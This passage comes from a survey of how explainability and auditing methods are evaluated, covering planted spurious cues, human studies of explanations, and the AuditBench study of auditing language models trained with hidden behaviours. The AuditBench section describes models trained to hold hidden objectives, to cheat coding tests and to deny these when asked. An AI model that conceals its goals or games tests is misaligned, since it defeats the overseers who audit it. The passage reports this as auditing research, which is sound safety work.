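In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help users who don't know which spurious cue to look for. They added artificial cues to training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested feature attribution and two other methods, one based on human concepts and one that ranks training examples by their relevance to a prediction.

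All three were ineffective when the user didn't already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight the background, but the user has to suspect blur before they can use the heatmap to confirm it. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a spurious cue when it didn't. An auditor who trusted them could miss a real flaw or spend time repairing a model that had none.

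*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all. It compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious cue with explanations of models that don't. Its score can be used for different types of explanation. A clear difference shows that the explanations contain information about the cue, but an auditor might still miss it, because auditors usually have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

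### Auditing language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also built known answers into language models to test tools for investigating them. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human investigators with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can start each test with no memory of earlier ones.

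Researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Many of them admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to confess. The weaker of two training methods only showed good examples of not confessing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

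The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
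| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Five tools that do look inside or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, these five tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

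One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often name. It helped with a model that opposed AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to governance and regulation. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with automatic prompts, so the autoencoder's advantage over chatting doesn't show that finding the behaviour requires looking inside the model.

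A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator doesn't use. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may use such evidence better. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator, and a low rate doesn't prove that the tool's output was wrong.

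### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A good result on planted flaws is useful only if it also holds for flaws that nobody planted. Planted flaws could be easier to find because they are stronger, simpler or easier to name.

There is good evidence that the traces of planted behaviours can be unusually strong. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models that had been given narrow additional training, for example in one unusual behaviour. They compared each model's activations on unrelated text before and after this training. From the differences, an automated investigator could work out what the training had been for. The traces even overpowered those of ordinary chat training, so Minder and colleagues concluded that they are artificially strong. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated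 data as possible when planting a behaviour.

Planted flaws are also easy to name, often by design. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would recognise, such as a strawberry or a jaguar's coat. Hoffmann and colleagues' bird classifiers relied on compression traces, which would be much harder to describe. The failures on style trojans and blurred backgrounds suggest that methods have more trouble with flaws that affect a whole area of the image than with those that come from one object.

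The AuditBench results show that a tool's success doesn't transfer reliably even between planted flaws. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The hardest group had learned them from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned them from documents that described them. This tool makes a model continue raw text, so it may simply bring back those descriptions, which don't usually exist for a natural flaw.

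However, some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models to conceal their behaviour, while the snow classifier had no such training. There is also some direct evidence that tools can find natural flaws. Casper and colleagues report that SNAFUE automatically reproduced examples of a weakness that earlier researchers had found by hand, in which pasting one ordinary picture into another fools a classifier. But this weakness was already known, and Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

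When a method fails to find a planted flaw, the failure is more informative if the flaw was easy to find. If an attribution method can't highlight a conspicuous patch that changes the output over 90% of the time, a developer has little reason to expect it to highlight a subtler one. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about what failure means, because their test included only 12 trojans and the results may depend on how they designed the survey.

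### When a method finds no flaw

A method that finds no flaw shows little unless we know how often it detects flaws of the kind in question. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that her tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool would find the behaviour 58% of the time, the best overall rate in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the probability to

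0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

If an audit would find the behaviour only 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models, finding nothing lowers the probability that the behaviour is present from 50% to only about 44%. If the audit can't detect that kind of behaviour at all, the probability stays at 50%. Repeating the audit doesn't help in that case, because every attempt would miss the behaviour.

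False alarms weaken the evidence further. If a tool reports a flaw in 58% of sound models as well as 58% of flawed ones, its results don't help distinguish the two. AuditBench can't measure the false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't count against the investigator. Casper and colleagues' survey likewise offered eight possible triggers for every trojan but didn't test whether people would see a trigger in images from a sound network. To learn how much evidence a clean result provides, evaluators would have to include models without a planted flaw and let investigators answer that they found nothing.

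## What studies with people can establish

An explanation that reveals a model's flaw is useful only if somebody notices the flaw. Studies with people, such as Casper and colleagues' survey on trojans, test how an explanation affects what a person believes or does.

### Four measures

Suppose some doctors use the flu classifier together with LIME's lists of symptoms. Researchers could measure four things.

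- *Ratings.* The doctors say how clear or convincing they find the lists, or how far they trust the model. Ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, though they may predict whether people will want to use an explanation method.
- *Predicting the model's output.* The doctors guess what the model will answer for a patient. This is the simulatability test that researchers also use for written explanations and synthesised images. If the doctors guess better with the lists than without them, the lists have taught them something true about the model's behaviour. They may still not use this knowledge when they treat patients.
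- *Spotting the model's errors.* The doctors see the model's diagnosis and say whether it is right. This shows whether they know when to rely on the model. A good doctor may notice a wrong diagnosis from the record alone, so the researchers also need a group that sees no explanations.
- *Accuracy of person and model together.* The doctors make the diagnosis with the model's help, and the researchers count the correct ones. This is closest to what most users want, but the result also depends on the doctors' skill and the model's accuracy.

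Better error spotting doesn't always make the team more accurate. If people only accept or reject the model's outputs, and rejecting a wrong output counts as a correct decision, then

team accuracy = share of right outputs × how often people accept them + share of wrong outputs × how often people reject them

Suppose that with explanation A, people accept 95% of correct outputs and reject 20% of wrong ones. With explanation B, they accept 85% of correct outputs and reject 60% of wrong ones.

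| Model's accuracy | Team accuracy with A | Team accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

People always catch three times as many errors with B as with A, but when the model is right 90% of the time, the team of person and model performs better with A. In that case, both teams would do better if they accepted all of the model's answers.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

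Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared several of these measures in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), using two kinds of explanation. A simulated AI judged whether a plate of food contained more than a given percentage of fat. It explained its answer either with photographs of four similar plates, much as a prototype explanation would, or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

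In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. In the second experiment, 18 people worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one kind after the other.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
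| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decision preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's errors when using them. Researchers who collected only ratings would therefore have recommended the explanation that led people to miss more errors. They would have found no difference if they had measured only predictions. Preferences also reversed between the two experiments, so the explanation people like during a prediction task may not be the one they like when making decisions.

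Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists more demanding in the prediction task, where they had to study the explanations. When they were free to ignore the explanations, they may have followed the AI's recommendation instead of checking the list. In a further study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

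Explanations helped overall. People's accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. But if the AI was as accurate here as in the prediction experiment, where it was right 75% of the time, people would have done just as well by always agreeing with it.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The AI was simulated, so the study could not test whether the explanations were faithful to a real model. It shows that the explanations people like most may not be the most useful, but it does not establish that examples are generally better than lists.

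### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large publication database (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Only 253 of them had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, tested an explanation method on people. In contrast, Keane and colleagues report that 21% of the 100 counterfactual methods they surveyed had been tested with users.

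The two figures differ partly because the surveys counted different things. Suh and colleagues started from every paper that used words like "explainable AI", presumably including many that only applied an existing method. Their search missed papers that mentioned a test with people only in the main text. It also missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study", because it looked for "human" or "user" combined with words like "test", "trial" or "interview", but not with "study". Keane and colleagues surveyed a much smaller literature, mostly papers that proposed a method.

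The 0.7% is therefore probably far too low an estimate of the share of new methods that researchers test on people. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. But they cite the review by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers evaluated explanations with users, which is close to Keane and colleagues' figure.

The 21% isn't exact either. Keane and colleagues also write that 25 of the 100 method papers, or 25%, tested their own method on people. The 21% seems to come from dividing 25 by all 117 papers in the survey, some of which tested counterfactuals without proposing a method.

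Both surveys also found weaknesses in the tests. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether people thought the method was explainable. Keane and colleagues found that many studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all, which can't show whether a particular method is better than other methods.

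### Do automatic scores predict what people like?

If automatic scores matched people's judgments, researchers could run fewer user studies. But sparsity scores may not match them. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues (2020) in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven automatic scores with people's ratings. They trained classifiers on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They generated all the counterfactuals with one method and chose 85 that covered a wide range of scores.

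Each of the 167 participants in the final sample rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The counterfactuals appeared as tables with the changed features highlighted. Participants rated whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers to the five questions were closely related, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined rating.

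Three of the automatic scores were sparsity, proximity and a version of the oracle score. The other four were:

- *closeness*, the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training cases;
- *diversity*, which here means how unrelated the changed features are to each other;
- *trust score*, which measures how much nearer the counterfactual is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class;
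- *completeness*, the share of the importance of the model's top five features, as measured by SHAP, that belongs to the features the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.307, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Results differed widely between datasets.

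| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Weight categories | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Diversity correlated negatively with ratings of the mushroom counterfactuals and positively with ratings of the weight counterfactuals, so a developer couldn't use it to predict ratings on a new dataset. Some of the other significant results may also be due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings (including the combined one) and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of these would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no score were related to the ratings.

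Liedeker and colleagues then tested whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured accuracy by R² on counterfactuals the models hadn't seen. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average rating. The average R² was −1.253 for linear regression and −0.474 for random forests, the best of the five.

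Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. The best combination used three scores and reached 0.33, but it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals, so this result probably overstates how well it would work on new ones. Using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse.

It is less clear which changes people preferred. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. However, the paper gives a rating scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No") and doesn't mention reversing it. If higher numbers meant worse ratings, the negative correlations would show that people preferred larger changes, and the positive correlation with the trust score would show that they preferred counterfactuals with lower trust scores. Either way, the correlations are weak and vary between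 datasets.

The study also had only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within each dataset, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers reply that a score worth using in place of people should show a large effect. This is reasonable, but participants agreed little with each other and even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, which would weaken the correlation with any score. Counterfactuals from other methods, or ratings from doctors instead of lay people, might also give different results.

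The study's most important limit is that it collected only ratings. These are good evidence against using these seven scores to measure plausibility, but they don't show that the scores fail at other purposes, such as measuring how far a counterfactual is from real data. They also don't show whether people would have made better decisions after seeing counterfactuals with better scores.

### Heatmaps and nearest examples on the same model

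In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared how well two kinds of explanation helped people spot errors by one image classifier, ResNet-34. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three other groups also saw a heatmap, and a fifth also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph by the network's measure.

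Two of the heatmaps came from attribution methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation (EP). The third came from a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier.

The study had 320 lay participants, with at least 30 in each group. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images. The table gives average accuracy.

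| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| EP heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people did best with the nearest examples. They did significantly better than with GradCAM or the object heatmap, but the main text doesn't report a significance test against the group without explanations. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the nearest examples or EP than with no explanation. Similar breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know dogs, so the examples may have made wrong labels more convincing.

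Whether nearest examples helped or harmed people on dog breeds also depended on the mix of images, including how often the classifier was wrong. The classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the chosen images, far more than in ordinary use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset, people shown nearest examples reached 82.88% accuracy. They did better than every other group and slightly better than a simple program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence threshold (81.14%).

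The object heatmap contained no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with GradCAM. Researchers therefore can't infer from good team accuracy that an explanation is faithful, because it may help people simply by directing their attention to the object.

Before each question, every participant, including those in the control group, saw three randomly chosen training images of the predicted class. The comparison therefore shows what the nearest examples added to random ones. It might have found a larger benefit if the control group had seen no examples.

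Nguyen and colleagues also checked three common automatic scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The highest correlation between any of these scores and people's accuracy was 0.22. In a follow-up with only 11 machine learning researchers, accuracy was again higher with nearest examples (76.67%) than with GradCAM (68.00%).

### HIVE: trusting explanations of wrong predictions

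*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, with two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 studies with 50 people each. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks for one prototype after another and chooses each branch based on whether it finds a match.

In the *agreement* task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. The classes were bird species with their names hidden, so people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

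| Method | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct class when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

On average, people believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. They believed correct predictions more often, but only by 5 percentage points for GradCAM and 20 for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the belief came from the explanations. People may tend to believe a model's predictions anyway.

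The ranking of explanation methods depends on the task. GradCAM was by far the best in the distinction task when the model was right, with people picking the correct class 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But in the agreement task, it was among the worst at helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. When the model was wrong in the distinction task, people with GradCAM picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. They could still identify the class the model had predicted 53.6% of the time, so an explanation can help people identify a model's prediction without helping them judge whether it is right.

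These results are weak evidence about which family is best. Each method explained a different network, and one network's mistakes may have been easier to spot than another's. Kim and colleagues used guessing as the baseline because the class names were hidden, so people without explanations would have had no relevant information. That baseline makes sense for the distinction task, but it doesn't show how much an explanation adds to a label and a confidence score.

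The studies also differed in length and in how much information participants saw. ProtoPNet's studies took 13.6 minutes on average, and GradCAM's took 6.9. Pilot participants had found ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelming, so people in the main study saw most of its decisions already made and judged only the last two. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out most of the technical detail. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity values these models use and separates the prototypes by class, which the models do not do. The results therefore apply to simplified versions of the prototype explanations, though the full versions might have been too complicated to help.

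After the tasks, participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over a model with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Given how often they had believed wrong predictions, they may have valued the explanations more than their performance on the tasks justified.

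### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because studies with people take time and money, some researchers use language models instead. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) first had 206 people rate 30 scenarios on eight criteria, including feasibility, fairness and overall satisfaction. They wrote the scenarios mostly by adapting the output of counterfactual algorithms. The resulting dataset is called CounterEval.

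After removing 10 unreliable respondents, the researchers averaged the ratings and sorted each average into "low", "medium" or "high". They then trained versions of Llama 3 to predict the category, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

The best models were right 85% of the time when the test included scenarios from the training data. For example, a model might learn how people rated a scenario's feasibility, then predict their satisfaction with it. This made the test easier because ratings on different criteria tended to rise and fall together. On six scenarios that the models hadn't seen, the best accuracy was 81%. GPT-4, without any training on the ratings, reached 63% on the easier test and 58% on the harder one.

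Accuracy on the unseen scenarios also varied between criteria. After training, the best model was right every time about understandability, but it had already reached 92% before training, the researchers had written every scenario to be clear, and no average understandability rating was low. The trained model was right only 50% of the time about whether people believed the suggested change would work, which matters much more to someone deciding whether to follow the advice.

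Comparing a model's predictions with average ratings hides disagreement between people. Suppose a counterfactual explanation says that a loan applicant would be approved if they worked ten more hours a week. If half the respondents rate the feasibility of this change at 6 and the other half, who have young children, rate it at 1, the average is 3.5. A model that predicts "medium" would be scored as correct even though nobody gave that rating. It would also make the same prediction for a change that everybody found moderately feasible.

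Domnich and colleagues also trained separate models to imitate four individual respondents. Accuracy was 87% to 90% for three respondents but only 66% for the fourth. These tests again included familiar scenarios, and four people are too few to show how well the approach would work for others.

Even a language model that imitated the ratings perfectly would measure only plausibility. The respondents didn't have to predict a model's output or make a decision with the model's help, so a language model trained on their answers can't show whether an explanation would help anyone do either. Domnich and colleagues also warn that developers might optimise explanations to score well with the language model instead of satisfying the people it represents.

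Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the images made by CECAS, their counterfactual method. It scored them from 1 to 10 for flipping the prediction, changing little, staying close to the original and looking realistic. CECAS had the highest average on seven of eight datasets. On one set of smiling faces, it scored 8.55, compared with 8.19 for an earlier method.

They take these scores as strong evidence that their counterfactuals are the most interpretable. This doesn't follow, because the main text doesn't compare GPT-4o's scores with ratings from people. They also instructed GPT-4o to consider whether the changed regions were causally relevant, so it may share CECAS's bias against changing spurious cues that a classifier uses.

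Language models can also stand in for people in prediction tests. These tests are less circular because researchers can check each prediction against what the explained model does. But explanations that help a language model predict may not help people, as Hong and Roth found with written explanations. A stand-in can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but they need to compare it with people on the same task before relying on it.

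### A fair comparison between families

Suppose a wildlife agency uses a classifier to tell wolves from dogs in photographs, and its staff decide which labels to accept. The agency wants to know whether staff would decide best with counterfactual, prototype, adversarial or generative explanations. A fair study would give each kind of explanation to a different group of staff and measure how often each group makes the right decision.

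Every group should see explanations of the same model. This is hardest for methods like ProtoPNet, which can explain only networks with prototypes built in. Researchers could apply the other methods to ProtoPNet as well, but the results might not hold for ordinary networks. They could instead use nearest training examples, but that would test a different kind of prototype explanation.

The groups should also have the same time and the same basic information, including the photograph, the label and the confidence score. A synthesised image for the "wolf" output isn't tied to any one photograph, so people would study it beforehand, and that time should count too. Nearest examples give people extra photographs of wolves or dogs, which could help even if the choice of photographs gave no information about the model. Every other group should therefore see the same number of randomly chosen training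 photographs.

One control group should get everything the other participants get except the explanation. Another could get a placebo, such as a heatmap made without using the classifier. If people do as well with the placebo as with the real explanations, the benefit probably doesn't come from learning about the classifier. The researchers should also report how accurate the classifier is on its own, because people working with it can benefit from explanations and still do worse than the classifier alone.

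The test needs enough photographs the classifier mislabels, such as dogs in snow and wolves on grass. Researchers should report separately how often people accept correct labels and how often they reject wrong ones. They can then use the formula for team accuracy to estimate how accurate the team would be at the agency's real error rate. The estimate could be wrong because people who see many errors during a study may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

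Researchers should choose the main outcome, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before they collect data. Otherwise, they could make almost any method look good. Buçinca and colleagues' results would favour ingredient lists if the main outcome were preference, but similar plates if it were error spotting. For dog breeds, nearest examples could look helpful or harmful depending on how researchers weight the images.

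The groups also have to be large enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet study, individual accuracy in the control group had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 4 points between two groups 80% of the time takes about 63 people per group, roughly twice as many as that study had. A study with one group for each of the four families and two control groups would need nearly 400 people, and more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.
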